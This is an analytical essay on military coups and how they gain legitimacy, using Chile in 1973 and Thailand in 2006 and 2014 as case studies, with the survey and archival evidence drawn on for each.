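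The 2019 protesters wanted to end a dictatorship, while the 2021 protesters wanted to end power-sharing with civilians. Generals who claim a popular mandate need evidence of what most people wanted, and a crowd that agrees with them doesn't provide it.

The 2019 coup also met Varol's first conditions, since it responded to popular opposition and removed an authoritarian ruler. It looked promising for two years but failed because elections were never held. Early elections don't guarantee lasting democracy either. Dahl and Gleditsch cite an estimate by the political scientist Michael Miller that half of all democratic transitions after coups fail within ten years. Of Varol's three cases, only Portugal avoided another successful coup. Egypt's army let people vote after removing Mubarak in 2011 but overthrew the winner in 2013, and Turkey's army intervened again in 1971 and 1980.

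### How a coup gains acceptance

Officers who have just seized power need people to obey them right away and can't wait years for the coup to be judged. Grewal and Kureshi (2018), in *How to sell a coup*, point out that coup leaders have to justify both why they should rule and how they came to power, while most other leaders have to justify only why they should rule.

Plotters often claim that the old government had become intolerable, and some complaints win more support than others. In one survey experiment, about 5% of participants thought that bad economic times could justify a coup, about 20% thought high crime could, and nearly half thought high corruption could. The participants weren't a representative sample of Americans, so the differences between these figures matter more than the figures themselves. If other publics react similarly, officers gain more by accusing a president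 of stealing than by blaming him for a recession. But approving of an imagined coup in a survey is much easier than accepting a real one in your own country.

Crowds can also make a coup look more popular than it is. Albrecht and colleagues cite research by Amy Austin Holmes and Kevin Koehler, who used opinion surveys to study cases in which the army removed an unpopular ruler amid wide opposition. They found that people who rejected the existing government did not necessarily support military intervention. A general can therefore cite mass protests as evidence that the protesters want the president to leave, but not that they want military rule.

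Elections are the usual way to answer that objection. In *Electoral Reversals*, Goemans and Marinov (2011) found that most successful coups before 1990 installed a leader durably in power, while most later ones led to competitive elections, a change they attribute largely to pressure from abroad. However, some coup leaders hold the promised vote and win it themselves, which may make them harder to criticize than dictators who never held an election.

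Grewal and Kureshi studied military coup regimes from 1946 to 2014 and argue that officers who remove an elected leader are less likely to hold elections than those who remove an unelected one, except when US military aid is tied to holding them. Although officers who overthrow an elected government have more to excuse, a new election would draw attention to the one they overturned, and the party they removed might win again. Grewal and Kureshi illustrate their argument with Nigeria's 1983 coup and Egypt's 2013 coup. A promise of elections therefore deserves more trust from officers who have removed a dictator than from those who have removed an elected president, unless a foreign government can punish them for breaking it.

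Courts can also give the new rulers a legal claim to office. Asiedu writes in *Guinea, Gabon, and the judicial certification of post-coup rule in Africa* that judges in both countries certified elections held after coups without requiring genuine democracy, and so turned military rulers into constitutional presidents. Anyone who challenges such a president for having taken power by force must then also argue against a court ruling and an election result.

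## Does polarization bring coups? Chile in 1973

Chile's lower house of Congress addressed the armed forces before the coup, whereas the judges in Guinea and Gabon approved their new rulers after soldiers had taken power. On 22 August 1973 the house declared that President Salvador Allende's government had broken the constitutional order, and it urged the officers in his cabinet to put this right. Twenty days later the armed forces overthrew Allende, and General Augusto Pinochet ruled Chile until 1990.

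Allende, a Marxist, led Popular Unity, a coalition of Socialists, Communists and smaller parties. He won the presidency in 1970 with just over 36% of the vote in a three-way race. Accounts of his fall usually attribute it to polarization, but they differ on whether the division was among voters or mainly among party leaders. If it was mainly among party leaders, they turned to soldiers to settle a conflict that most citizens might have left to the next election.

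### The loss of the political centre

The political scientist Juan Linz compared failed democracies in a project with Alfred Stepan, whose study of Brazil described the army as an arbiter. Linz thought even strong enemies of democracy seldom bring it down without help from parties that claim to accept it but excuse their allies' violence or sound out the army. He called such parties "semiloyal". As more parties behave this way, those still willing to compromise run out of partners.

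Much of the project's volume on Chile, *The Breakdown of Democratic Regimes* (Valenzuela, 1978), is about the erosion of the political centre. Left, centre and right each had roughly a third of the voters, so none could govern for long without a partner. For decades the Radical Party had occupied the centre and made deals with both left and right. In the 1960s the Christian Democrats replaced it as the main centre party. They had an ambitious programme, won the presidency outright in 1964 under Eduardo Frei, and saw less need to bargain.

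Frei's reforms went too far for the right and not far enough for the left. His Christian Democratic Party's share of the congressional vote fell from 43% in 1965 to 31% in 1969, according to the US Senate's Church Committee report, *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975). His successor, Allende, needed the party's votes to pass laws. The two sides negotiated in 1972 and again in mid-1973 but failed to reach a lasting agreement. Valenzuela thinks moderates on both sides could have struck a deal but were unwilling to risk a break with their own militants.

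Chile's constitution made the deadlock harder to escape. Allende's term ran until 1976 whether or not he had a majority in Congress, whereas a prime minister who loses his majority can resign or call an election. In *Origins and Characteristics of the Chilean Party System*, Valenzuela (1985) proposed that Chile adopt a parliamentary system.

Bermeo (2003), in *Ordinary People in Extraordinary Times*, places more of the blame on leaders. She studied twenty cases and concluded that people's political positions stay surprisingly stable even as democracies collapse. The public's apparent rush to the extremes usually comes from a wider franchise, newly mobilized voters and politicians who defect from their parties. She considers Germany, where many voters did switch to the Nazis, an exception. She argues that politicians polarize themselves and then mistake the actions of a few people for what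 most people want.

Valenzuela and Bermeo both blame leaders for failing to compromise. This leaves open whether Chile's leaders could have compromised and kept their voters.

### What voters wanted

The best nationwide evidence is the congressional election of March 1973. Popular Unity won 44% of the vote, down from 49.7% in the local elections of 1971, according to *Political Mobilization and Breakdown of Democracy in Chile*. Despite shortages, inflation and a national strike, its share was still well above the 36% Allende won in 1970. The opposition won a majority, but not the two-thirds of the Senate that, the Church Committee notes, might have let it impeach Allende.

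So voters had not deserted the government or given its opponents the numbers to remove it. But the Christian Democrats had allied with the conservative National Party for the election, which turned a three-way contest into one between two blocs. That supports Valenzuela's view that the centre had stopped acting as a centre.

The electorate had also grown quickly. *Living in Actually Existing Democracies* reports that 29.1% of voting-age Chileans cast ballots in 1952 and 69.1% in March 1973, and argues that this rapid inclusion reflected polarization and helped radicalize politics. These figures fit Bermeo's emphasis on new voters. They also limit how far her argument can excuse the public, because new voters can move an electorate left even if no individual changes his mind, and leaders then face a different public.

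Opinion surveys allow a closer look. The sociologist Eduardo Hamuy polled Chileans repeatedly in these years, and Miranda Leibe and Retamal Iturriaga (2018), in *Opinión pública en Chile durante la unidad popular*, used his data to ask whether citizens were as polarized as their leaders. They grouped respondents by the party closest to their ideas and left out those who named none. Adding up the parties in each group gives these totals:

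| Closest party | August 1970 | February 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 35.5% | 48.2% |
| Centre | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Right | 22.3% | 11.3% |

The centre barely moved, and the Christian Democrats' share rose from 37.6% to 38.7%. In 1973 only about 1% of respondents chose the extreme left and 0.3% the extreme right.

Most people did not want the army to govern, either. Herrera and Morales (2023), in *Public Opinion, Democracy, and the Armed Forces*, found that about 25% of those surveyed in 1972 and 1973 supported a military government. Among people who placed themselves in the centre, opposition to one fell slightly, from 73% in mid-1972 to 67% in February 1973, while support rose from 23% to 27%. Miranda Leibe and Retamal Iturriaga nonetheless describe the centre's opposition as steady at around 70%.

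This is good evidence for Bermeo, but the surveys are limited. The last one was taken seven months before the coup, and much happened in between. It also seems to have overstated support for the centre and missed many conservatives. In the election a month after that survey, the Christian Democrats won a little under 30% of the vote and the National Party a little over 20%.

A more basic problem is that a person's place on a left-right scale doesn't show how much he fears the other side. A Christian Democrat could have held the same opinions in 1973 as in 1970 and still come to find Allende's rule intolerable.

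Some ordinary Chileans certainly wanted Allende overthrown. The Nation's eyewitness account, *How Middle-Class Chileans Contributed to the Overthrow of Salvador Allende*, describes an angry middle class as the mass base of the movement against him, and criticizes scholars for studying it far less than the CIA or the generals. Hamuy's surveys are consistent with this. If a quarter of the public wanted military rule, that was more than enough people to fill the streets of Santiago, and a politician watching them could easily have mistaken them for the majority.

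### From the truck strike to the tank revolt

Chile's politicians had reason to think the army was a safe arbiter. Chile had been a democracy without interruption since 1932, as Schlotterbeck writes in a chapter of *When Democracy Breaks*, and the military had a reputation for staying out of politics. Herrera and Morales studied surveys in which respondents considered the armed forces reliable and politically neutral.

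Allende was the first to draw on that reputation. In October 1972 truck owners began a strike, and other business groups joined. The owners themselves were on strike, unlike in Argentina, where workers' strikes later drove business owners toward the officers. Early in November Allende appointed the army commander, General Carlos Prats, as interior minister. *Chile: The Balanced View*, a collection of articles about the Allende years, says the appointment was meant to guarantee a fair election in March.

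The conflict eased for a while, but the appointment also divided the armed forces, which had until then stayed fairly distant from the parties' quarrels. Prats was willing to give the government the benefit of the doubt in nearly every dispute, but other officers were not. Allende had acted lawfully and wanted the army to support a government rather than remove one, but he had made officers into political referees before the opposition appealed to them.

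After the March election the opposition had no realistic way to impeach Allende. On 28 June newspapers close to the government reported a plot in the barracks. The *Diario de Sesiones del Senado* (Senado de Chile, 1973), the Senate's verbatim record, shows that opposition members called a special session that day. One of them complained that the government had announced something so serious without telling Congress what it knew.

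The next morning Lieutenant Colonel Roberto Souper sent the tanks of the Second Armored Regiment against the presidential palace. Prats led the troops who stopped him, and the revolt collapsed within hours. Patria y Libertad, a right-wing paramilitary group, claimed responsibility for it two weeks later in a Santiago newspaper.

The Senado de Chile record shows that the Senate met for eight minutes that afternoon to hear the positions of the Christian Democrats and a smaller party, the Radical Left, and that on 3 July it debated and rejected a bill to put the whole country under a state of siege for ninety days. Opposition senators had grounds to worry about how Allende would use emergency powers. But officers could also see that the parties would not unite behind the government, even four days after a coup attempt. Kinney considers such a united front the best defence against coups.

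The senators were paying attention to the crisis. The Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional's *Discusión en el Senado de la República de Chile* (2013) reviewed 68 sessions between June and September 1973 and found that 23 dealt with it.

### Prats resigns

A second truck owners' strike began in July and lasted until the coup. On 21 August wives of army officers demonstrated outside Prats's home, and police broke up the protest with tear gas. According to *Chile: The Balanced View*, the incident caused so much dissension in the armed forces that Prats decided the next day to resign as army commander and defence minister. Two generals who had helped him defeat the tank revolt resigned too. Pinochet, who had also backed the government in June, took command of the army on 23 August.

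The protest by officers' wives at the commander's door was small, but it may have helped the plotters more than the big marches did. Civilian marches left generals guessing what their colleagues thought, while the wives' protest gave the commander and the other generals a fairly direct sign. It also helped drive out the man most likely to lead troops against a coup.

### What the Chamber asked of the officers

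The Chamber of Deputies passed its resolution by 81 votes to 47 (*Agreement of the Chamber of Deputies of Chile*, 1973) on the day Prats decided to resign. Christian Democrats, the National Party and the Radical Left voted for it. During the session, the deputy Claudio Orrego had argued for a formal statement to the president about the gravity of the situation (Peña Torres, *A 50 años del 11 de Septiembre*, 2023).

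The resolution accused the government of bypassing Congress, ignoring court orders, encouraging illegal seizures of property and supporting illegal armed groups. According to *Chile: The Balanced View*, it urged the military ministers to "put an end" to these violations and warned that if they did not, they would compromise "the national and professional character of the armed forces". An earlier draft had declared the government illegitimate, but the version that passed did not.

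Defenders of the resolution read it as a lawful rebuke. Congress couldn't impeach Allende, so it told him and his ministers to obey the constitution. Economía y Sociedad, a magazine that republished the resolution for the coup's fiftieth anniversary, stresses that Allende himself had brought the commanders into the cabinet. On this reading, the deputies addressed the commanders as members of the government and didn't ask anyone to overthrow it.

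Allende replied that asking the armed forces to carry out government functions outside his authority amounted to promoting a coup. Many on the left still agree. An archive that published the text of the Cámara de Diputados de Chile's *La declaración del quiebre de la democracia chilena* (1973) says in its introduction that the declaration created the conditions for the coup.

The argument continued in the Chamber in August 2023, when deputies voted 50 to 42, with one abstention, to have the 1973 resolution read aloud, and a shouting match followed. El Mercurio de Antofagasta's *Lectura de declaración de 1973 causa discusión a gritos y duro altercado* (2023) reports that right-wing parties gave the resolution their full legal backing, and that supporters of the coup had used it for many years as a legal justification.

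The resolution never tells soldiers to remove the president, which supports the defenders, but the way the opposition circulated it supports the critics. An opposition account in *Chile: The Balanced View* says the opposition sent it specifically to the armed forces, to emphasize that the regime would be illegal if it ignored Congress. That made the resolution a public signal that most of the Chamber considered the government unlawful. It came close to inviting a coup, but was vague enough for the deputies behind it to deny that they had done so.

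The plot began before the deputies' vote. According to the Church Committee, the CIA received reports throughout July and August about the plans of the group that carried out the coup. The vote could still have reassured hesitant officers, and it gave the new rulers a way to claim legality.

Kinney's explanation for why politicians recruit soldiers fits Chile only partly. Elite polarization was severe, but the opposition had just won a majority of the vote, so the electoral system was not obviously stacked against it. The resolution accused the government of seeking absolute power to build a totalitarian system. Supporters who believed that would have doubted that there would be another free election, which may explain why waiting until 1976 seemed dangerous to them.

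### American money

The opposition also had a foreign sponsor, the United States. A Senate committee led by Frank Church exposed the US operations in findings published on 4 December 1975. The National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes declassified documents, describes them as a decade-long effort that included fostering "a coup climate".

The Church Committee puts covert spending between Allende's election and the coup at $8 million in one passage and about $7 million in another. Either sum bought more than the official exchange rate would suggest, because dollars often fetched five times that rate on Chile's black market. More than half of the approved funds went to opposition parties. The newspaper El Mercurio received $1.5 million, and the CIA claimed in its documents that the propaganda effort had played a significant part in setting the stage for the coup. By 1973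 the agency was paying over 75% of the costs of a research organization whose staff drafted many of the opposition's bills.

Throughout these years the CIA worked to unite the Christian Democrats with the National Party, even though many Christian Democrats had supported Allende's main policies. It was also funding the Christian Democrats, and this foreign involvement complicates Valenzuela's account of the lost centre. The committee didn't establish that the party would have behaved differently without the money.

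Its evidence on the strikes is also mixed. Union funds could not have sustained the two long truck strikes, but the officials in Washington who approved covert operations never authorized money for the strikers. The CIA funded business groups that supported the strikers. In 1972 one of these groups passed $2,800 to strikers against the agency's rules. The CIA rebuked the group but gave it more money the following month. In August 1973 the US ambassador opposed a proposal to give the strikers $25,000, and the CIA station's request was never approved.

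The committee found that the United States had tried to provoke a coup in 1970 to keep Allende from taking office, but it found "no evidence" of direct covert US involvement in the 1973 coup. But the CIA had kept in contact with officers who were plotting, and in late 1971 it gave one Chilean officer a packet that included a forged letter, as part of a plan to turn the army against Allende's ties with Cuba. The committee concluded that Washington had probably given the impression that it "would not look with disfavor on a military coup".

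American economic pressure may have mattered more than the covert payments. US bilateral aid fell from $35 million in 1969 to $1.5 million in 1971, and short-term American commercial credit fell from around $300 million to around $30 million. Spare parts ran short, and by late 1972 about 30% of privately owned city buses were out of service for lack of parts or tires. These shortages could have angered both protesters and officers. The committee declined to judge whether foreign or domestic causes contributed more to Allende's fall.

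The staff who wrote the report called its judgments tentative, and it drew criticism at once. The Harvard Crimson's *Coverup in The Senate* (1975) complained that the conclusions "rest on a series of half-truths and omissions". The committee's failure to find direct involvement doesn't prove there was none. But the opposition represented more than half of Chile's voters, and the committee's evidence doesn't support the claim that the United States created it.

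### What the coup did to its supporters

On 11 September the armed forces seized power and bombed the presidential palace, where Allende died. The junta put Congress, which deputies had accused Allende of bypassing, into indefinite recess. It also censored the press and outlawed the parties of Popular Unity. It forced the Christian Democrats and the National Party into recess too, allowing them only routine administration.

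Frei, who had presided over the Senate during the crisis, defended the coup at first and later became a leading critic of the dictatorship. Patricio Aylwin, who led the Christian Democrats in 1973 and also accepted the coup, spent years in opposition before winning the 1989 presidential election. Prats went into exile in Argentina, where a car bomb killed him and his wife in September 1974.

Some civilians did gain influence. People who had worked with the CIA helped prepare an economic plan that became the basis for the junta's most important economic decisions. Economists had skills the officers lacked, while party politicians had little to offer once the soldiers were in power. But The Nation counts the middle-class protesters among the victims of the regime's economic policies.

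### Polarization and coups across countries

Chile is one case, and many polarized countries never have a coup. Most comparisons across countries rely on V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks experts to rate political conditions in each country and year. To rate polarization, the experts judge how much political differences affect social relationships, for example at work, in associations and at family gatherings. A country scores 0 if supporters of opposing camps are generally friendly to each other and 4 if they are generally hostile. A statistical model then combines the ratings and adjusts for experts who are stricter or less reliable than others.

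The Carnegie Endowment's *Reducing Pernicious Polarization* (2022) used these data to identify 105 episodes between 1900 and 2020 in which polarization fell. Severe division therefore doesn't always end in collapse. But polarization can also fall because a dictatorship has silenced one of the camps.

The measure has drawbacks for studying coups. It describes mass polarization, but in Chile party leaders drafted the resolutions and talked to officers. Experts also rate past years knowing what came next, so they may remember the months before September 1973 as more hostile than they were.

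No published study appears to have isolated the effect of polarization on coup attempts. *Polarization, Fragmentation, and Democratic Deconsolidation in Interwar Europe* (Kaftan and Bormann, 2025) comes fairly close. Kaftan and Bormann measure the ideological distance between parties and argue that both very high and very low polarization endanger democracy, especially where there are few parties. When parties are too alike, voters can't tell the government from the opposition. But they study the weakening of democracy in general, which can happen without military involvement.

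Even a good study of coup attempts could miss the effects of polarization, because they may offset each other. Polarization can make officers more eager to remove a president they loathe, but it can also divide the officer corps, so that each plotter can count on fewer colleagues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers want a coup in 4% of country-years and feel able to attempt one in 50% of those, giving a 2% risk of an attempt. If polarization doubled the first figure to 8% and halved the second to 25%, the risk would still be 2%.

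*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) offers a way to separate these effects. It uses cross-country data to estimate a model of coups in which the desirability of a coup, the strength of the regime and the quality of people's information have distinct roles. A researcher could use such a model to investigate which of these three factors polarization changes.

Forecasters rely on other signs. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* finds that the military's existing influence in government is the best predictor, more than six times as important as the next. The predicted risk is about 10 percentage points higher for countries that had a coup in the previous five years. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) recommends models that first estimate which countries are vulnerable, then when a crisis might bring down a vulnerable government. The earlier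 research it reviews links vulnerability to a weak civil society, low legitimacy and past coups, and timing to short-term crises.

Chile would have looked fairly safe by these signs in 1970. By mid-1973 there had been a tank revolt, and generals had served in the cabinet because civilian politicians could not settle their disputes. If polarization leads to coups partly by drawing officers into government, a study that holds military influence constant will underestimate polarization's effect.

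## Can a faction create the deadlock that brings in the army? Thailand in 2006 and 2014

Allende's opponents held a majority in Chile's Congress when they appealed to the officers. In Thailand, the opponents of the telecommunications billionaire Thaksin Shinawatra lost every national election from 2001 to 2011 to parties led by him or his allies. Yet the army removed a Shinawatra government in 2006 and another in 2014. Both times, protesters filled central Bangkok, the main opposition party boycotted an early election, judges annulled it, and soldiers seized power within months.

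This suggests that a faction can bring down a government without winning over most voters, if it makes the country ungovernable until the army steps in. But the protesters couldn't annul an election or declare martial law themselves, so they depended on the decisions of judges, palace figures and officers.

### Empty seats in April 2006

Thaksin came to power in 2001 promising universal health care and relief for indebted farmers, and won by a landslide in 2005. Sinpeng (2021), in *Opposing Democracy in the Digital Age*, argues that Thaksin's opponents turned against democracy because they felt permanently shut out of it.

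The media owner Sondhi Limthongkul began the campaign against Thaksin. In late 2005 he had an audience of more than 10,000 recite an oath to fight until the king could appoint a new leader. In January 2006 Thaksin's family sold its stake in Shin Corporation to a Singaporean investment company for about $1.9 billion and paid no tax on the sale. This was legal but caused an outcry. According to Tejapira's *Toppling Thaksin*, the first big rally took place on 4 February, and Sondhi and others founded the People's Alliance for Democracy, known as the Yellow Shirts, four days later.

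On 24 February Thaksin dissolved parliament and called an election for 2 April. The main opposition parties refused to stand. On 23 March the Alliance announced that it would ask King Bhumibol to intervene, as Dawn's *Thai monarch urged to end deadlock* (2006) reported. The Alliance wanted him to appoint a prime minister under Article 7 of the constitution, which it read as giving him that power.

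Suriyasai Katasila, an Alliance leader, later said that most supporters already wanted a royal appointment, and that the leaders feared being accused of abandoning them. Sinpeng cites a survey of about 500 Alliance supporters in which 74% favored such an appointment. Sondhi and another leader, the retired major general Chamlong Srimuang, also appealed to the army. Chamlong spoke of "a coup for the people" and reportedly told officers not to be afraid.

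The boycott worked because the election law required a candidate with no opponent to win votes from at least 20% of the constituency's registered voters. Thaksin's party won 460 of the 500 seats, but in 38 constituencies the leading candidate fell short of 20%, and parliament could not convene with seats unfilled. A minority too small to beat Thaksin nationally could therefore keep parliament from convening by staying home or casting blank votes in the constituencies where it was strongest.

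Thaksin met the king after the election and announced that he would not serve another term. On 25 April the king criticized the one-party election in a speech to senior judges. According to New Matilda's *Shifting the Political Deadlock* (2006), he insisted that it was not his job to appoint a prime minister. He asked the courts to find a solution. The opposition parties then dropped their demand for a royal appointment and agreed to contest a new election.

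Two weeks later the Constitutional Court annulled the April vote. Kongkirati (2024), in *Thailand*, notes that the court relied on a technicality, that voting booths had been placed in a way that violated voters' privacy. The cabinet set a new election for 15 October. The king had turned down the Alliance's request, and the new election offered a lawful way out of the deadlock, though Thaksin's party was likely to win it.

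### A coup before the next election

The army took power on 19 September, less than a month before that election. Kongkirati thinks the officers meant to stop it. In his account, earlier Thai coups had settled quarrels inside the army or unseated a government, and this was the first intended to interfere directly with an election. If he is right, the officers stepped in because the deadlock was about to end in Thaksin's favor, not because it had no end in sight.

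Sinpeng says a deal was still possible in the months before the coup. The Alliance was tiring, and Thaksin was losing support in his own party. But he had resumed his full duties in May, and his opponents no longer believed his promises. She calls the coup a choice by military elites, not an inevitable result of the crisis.

People close to the palace had a part in that choice. Prem Tinsulanonda, a former prime minister, headed the king's Privy Council and had been criticizing the government in speeches at military establishments. Sinpeng considers him the key figure behind the coup. The new prime minister, Surayud Chulanont, was a retired army chief and a member of the same council.

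The coup leader, General Sonthi Boonyaratklin (no relation to Sondhi the media owner), gave the protesters much of the credit. In a television interview five years later, he said people had been cheering the army on, and that "what happened was what the people wanted". He also said he had invited nobody into the plot, though many people had volunteered encouragement. Another general in the coup, Saprang Kallayanamit, was close to Sondhi and Chamlong.

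Sinpeng concludes from this that the Alliance was necessary to the coup's success, because it gave the plotters legitimacy. The generals' own statements are weak evidence for that, given how unreliable Singh found plotters' accounts in Ghana. The Alliance was also split over the coup. Its five top leaders declined in a joint statement to endorse it, although Sondhi openly welcomed it.

Opinion polls seemed to show overwhelming approval:

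| Poll | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suan Dusit | 20 September 2006 | 84% agreed with the coup, 16% did not |
| ABAC | 22 September 2006 | 83% expected politics to become calm again; 37% were worried |
| ABAC | 23 September 2006 | 92% thought the military dependable |

Sinpeng, who reports these figures, does not give the sample sizes. The pollsters also questioned people within four days of the takeover, when respondents were unlikely to criticize the soldiers frankly. In 2007 voters returned a party of Thaksin's allies to power. Some of these voters may have welcomed the calm without wanting to lose the government they had chosen.

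### What changed between the two movements

General Sonthi's junta planned to remove Thaksin, confiscate his assets, dissolve his party and put the opposition back in power. The Constitutional Court dissolved the party in May 2007, but its members formed a new one and won that year's election.

In 2008 the Yellow Shirts occupied Bangkok's airport. During this crisis General Anupong advised Prime Minister Somchai to resign, but the army did not stage a coup. The Constitutional Court dissolved the ruling party, and Kongkirati says military leaders then forced some of Thaksin's allies to switch sides and make Abhisit Vejjajiva of the Democrat Party prime minister. In 2010 Thaksin's supporters, the Red Shirts, occupied parts of Bangkok to demand an election. The army suppressed the protest, leaving at least 90 people dead. Thaksin's sister Yingluck won the next election, in 2011.

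By then Thaksin's opponents had seen soldiers and judges remove three governments led by him or his allies, without changing how people voted. The People's Democratic Reform Committee, formed in November 2013, drew a harsher conclusion than the Alliance had, and its slogan was "reform before elections". It wanted an unelected People's Council to run the country's reforms for two years without elections. Of the council's 400 members, 300 would represent occupations and the Committee would choose the rest.

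Many of the same people were involved. Four networks led by former Alliance leaders joined the new movement, and early protesters borrowed the Alliance's kitchen and mobile toilets. But the new leader, Suthep Thaugsuban, was a former deputy prime minister from the Democrat Party and had much better political connections than the television host who had led the Alliance. Sinpeng adds that he built a huge following on Facebook, which persuaded smaller protest groups to accept him.

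### Blocked polling stations in 2014

The protests began over an amnesty bill that could have allowed Thaksin to return from exile. The Senate rejected the bill, but the protesters stayed. On 9 December 2013, with 160,000 people around her office, Yingluck dissolved parliament and called an election for 2 February.

Suthep asked the police and military chiefs to choose sides. Lefevre (2013), in *Thai military chief rebuffs meeting request in blow to protesters*, reported three days later that the head of the armed forces had refused to meet him and that the crowds were shrinking. The army did not act then, which suggests that a large crowd and an open appeal are not enough to bring it in.

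The Democrats boycotted the election, as they had in 2006, but this time protesters also tried to stop people from voting. On 13 January they occupied seven major intersections in Bangkok. On 26 January they blocked access to 49 of the city's 50 advance polling stations. Nine southern provinces, where the Democrats were strongest, had no voting on election day. Nationwide turnout was 47%, compared with about 75% in the previous two elections. Kongkirati estimates that closed polling stations affected six million registered voters.

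The protesters couldn't have disrupted the election this way if officials had been determined to hold it. USIP's *Electing Peace Thailand Preventing Electoral Violence* (2017) faults the Election Commission for looking for pretexts to postpone the vote and for failing to request security at polling stations or move them to safer places. It also blames rivalry between the army and the police for leaving the election unprotected.

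On 21 March the Constitutional Court annulled the election. The news site Prachatai reported that the protesters' obstruction had contributed to the ruling. A court barred the government from using force to disperse the protesters. Yingluck remained as caretaker prime minister, without a parliament, until the Constitutional Court removed her from office on 7 May.

According to an army document seen by Reuters, soldiers needed a cabinet order to clear the streets, and a caretaker cabinet couldn't give one. A source told the agency that the military began to consider an "option B" at that point. The army chief, General Prayuth Chan-ocha, declared martial law on 20 May and seized power two days later.

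Prayuth said he had acted to restore order, and AFP's *Thai coup leader denies conspiracy with protesters* (2014) reports 28 deaths linked to the protests. International Crisis Group described gunmen targeting protest sites, and protesters assaulting Red Shirts and disrupting election registration. But people who wanted the army to intervene caused much of the disorder that Prayuth cited.

### What Suthep said about Prayuth

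On 21 June 2014, a month after the coup, Suthep spoke to about 100 supporters at a fundraising dinner in Bangkok. According to Bangkok Post's *Suthep in talks with Prayuth since 2010* (2014), he said that he and Prayuth had been discussing since 2010 how to root out Thaksin's influence, and chatted regularly on the messaging app Line. He also said that shortly before martial law, Prayuth told him that Suthep and his supporters were exhausted and that it was now the army's duty to take over.

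The junta denied it within two days. Its spokesman, Colonel Winthai Suwaree, said there had been "no private talk or communication" between the two men, according to Khaosod English's *Suthep's Claim of Army-PCAD Conspiracy Dismissed By Junta* (2014). He added that Prayuth could not have plotted against Yingluck because the army operates within the law. On 27 June Prayuth said on television, "It is not true," and reminded viewers that martial law prohibited political fundraising. Suthep then cancelled his remaining dinners.

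Both men had reasons to mislead. Suthep was speaking to donors, and had just told them that the movement had spent 1.4 billion baht, a billion of it from supporters' donations. Claiming that he had guided the army made that money look well spent. Prayuth needed Thais to believe that he had been neutral until the last moment. His spokesman's legal argument was worthless, because Prayuth had seized power illegally a month earlier.

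Suthep and Prayuth probably had some contact. Suthep was deputy prime minister during the 2010 unrest, so he would have had official reasons to deal with senior officers. Even according to the denial in Bangkok Post's *Prayuth denies Suthep's coup plotting claim*, Yingluck's government had assigned Prayuth to persuade all groups to negotiate. That task implies some communication with the protest leaders.

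Reporting from before the dinner is more useful because Suthep's boast can't have influenced it. In December 2013, Reuters' *Powerful forces revealed behind Thai movement* reported that two retired generals were backing Suthep, citing two military sources and a third person with connections to Thai generals. The two were Anupong, who had told Somchai to go in 2008, and Prawit Wongsuwan, a former defence minister. A later Reuters report, *Thailand Coup*, says that in the same month Prayuth was considering ways to intervene if Yingluck and Suthep could not agree, though it also quotes a claim that "there was no planning in advance".

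Together, these reports strongly suggest that Prayuth was thinking about a coup before May. They don't establish that he and Suthep had been plotting one since 2010, and the main evidence for that claim is Suthep's own word. Prayuth could also have prepared for a coup while Suthep hoped for one, without either directing the other.

### What the protest leaders gained and lost

Suthep got much of what he had marched for. The army removed the rest of Yingluck's government and suspended the constitution. It promised that reforms drafted by an appointed council would come before elections, and it took up some of his movement's proposals, including help for farmers. Thailand did not vote for a new parliament until 2019.

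But Suthep had no control over the soldiers. He went into a monastery in July 2014 and stayed for a year. By 2017 he was urging Prayuth to stay in power, which unsettled Democrats who wanted their own leader as prime minister, according to Khaosod English's *PCAD Democrats Say They're United* (2017). He helped found a party to support Prayuth and hoped to nominate him for prime minister. But Prayuth appeared to prefer Phalang Pracharat, a party formed to back him, which had attracted more than 100 former members of parliament and well-known politicians. In *Why Suthep, Prayut slowly drifted apart*, from the Bangkok newspaper The Nation, one of Prayuth's backers described Suthep's party as an "uncertain supporter".

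The Alliance had gained even less from the 2006 coup, which drove Thaksin from office but kept his allies out of government for little more than a year. The Reform Committee demanded that elections be postponed because those allies had returned to power.

### Would the army have acted anyway?

Kongkirati sees the protesters as secondary. In his account, both coups were mainly the work of an alliance between the palace and the military that dates from the 1950s. The alliance could not defeat Thaksin in elections, so it used force. The Reform Committee kept going for months because aristocrats, judges, technocrats and business families gave it money and protection. On this reading, parts of the establishment were behind both the protest faction and the army, so the faction didn't bring the army in from outside.

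The timing in 2006 supports him, since the army moved when the protests were fading. So does the fact that retired generals were backing Suthep months before the 2014 coup. Kinney's theory that politicians recruit officers when polarization is high and elections look stacked against them would also need adjusting. Thaksin's opponents complained of vote-buying and corruption, but they mostly lost because fewer people supported them.

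The protests still changed the situation the officers faced. Thaksin and Yingluck both responded to them by dissolving parliament, expecting an election to settle the dispute. This gave their opponents an election to undermine and left each prime minister with only caretaker authority.

| | 2006 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Who dissolved parliament | Thaksin | Yingluck |
| Who spoiled the election | Opposition parties, by boycotting it | Opposition parties, by boycotting it, and protesters, by blocking the vote |
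| Who annulled it | Constitutional Court, after the king's speech to judges | Constitutional Court |
| Who removed the prime minister | The army | Constitutional Court |
| Time from annulment to coup | About 19 weeks | About 9 weeks |

If Thaksin or Yingluck had kept a working parliament, officers would have had to overthrow a government with a sitting majority. They might still have done so, but they would have found it harder to justify as "restoring order". Kongkirati writes that the Reform Committee's protests paralysed politics and created the conditions for the 2014 takeover.

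The events of 2008 also suggest that deadlock doesn't automatically lead to a coup. The Yellow Shirts' airport protest caused as much disruption as their protests in 2006, but the government changed without a coup, through a court ruling and then pressure on members of parliament. A Thai minority could block elected governments, but only with the help, or at least the inaction, of institutions that the government didn't control. The same tactics would probably achieve much less in a country where the courts upheld a partial election and the police kept polling stations open.

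### Protests in 2025 and after

Anti-government protesters returned to Bangkok in 2025, angry at how Prime Minister Paetongtarn Shinawatra, Thaksin's daughter, had handled a border dispute with Cambodia. The Constitutional Court dismissed her that August over an ethics scandal, and on 5 September parliament elected the conservative Anutin Charnvirakul with 311 votes, according to *Harassment and prosecution of activists and critics persist as elections loom*, a report by the monitoring group CIVICUS republished by Hunter. Much as in 2008, her opponents had removed a Shinawatra from power without a coup.

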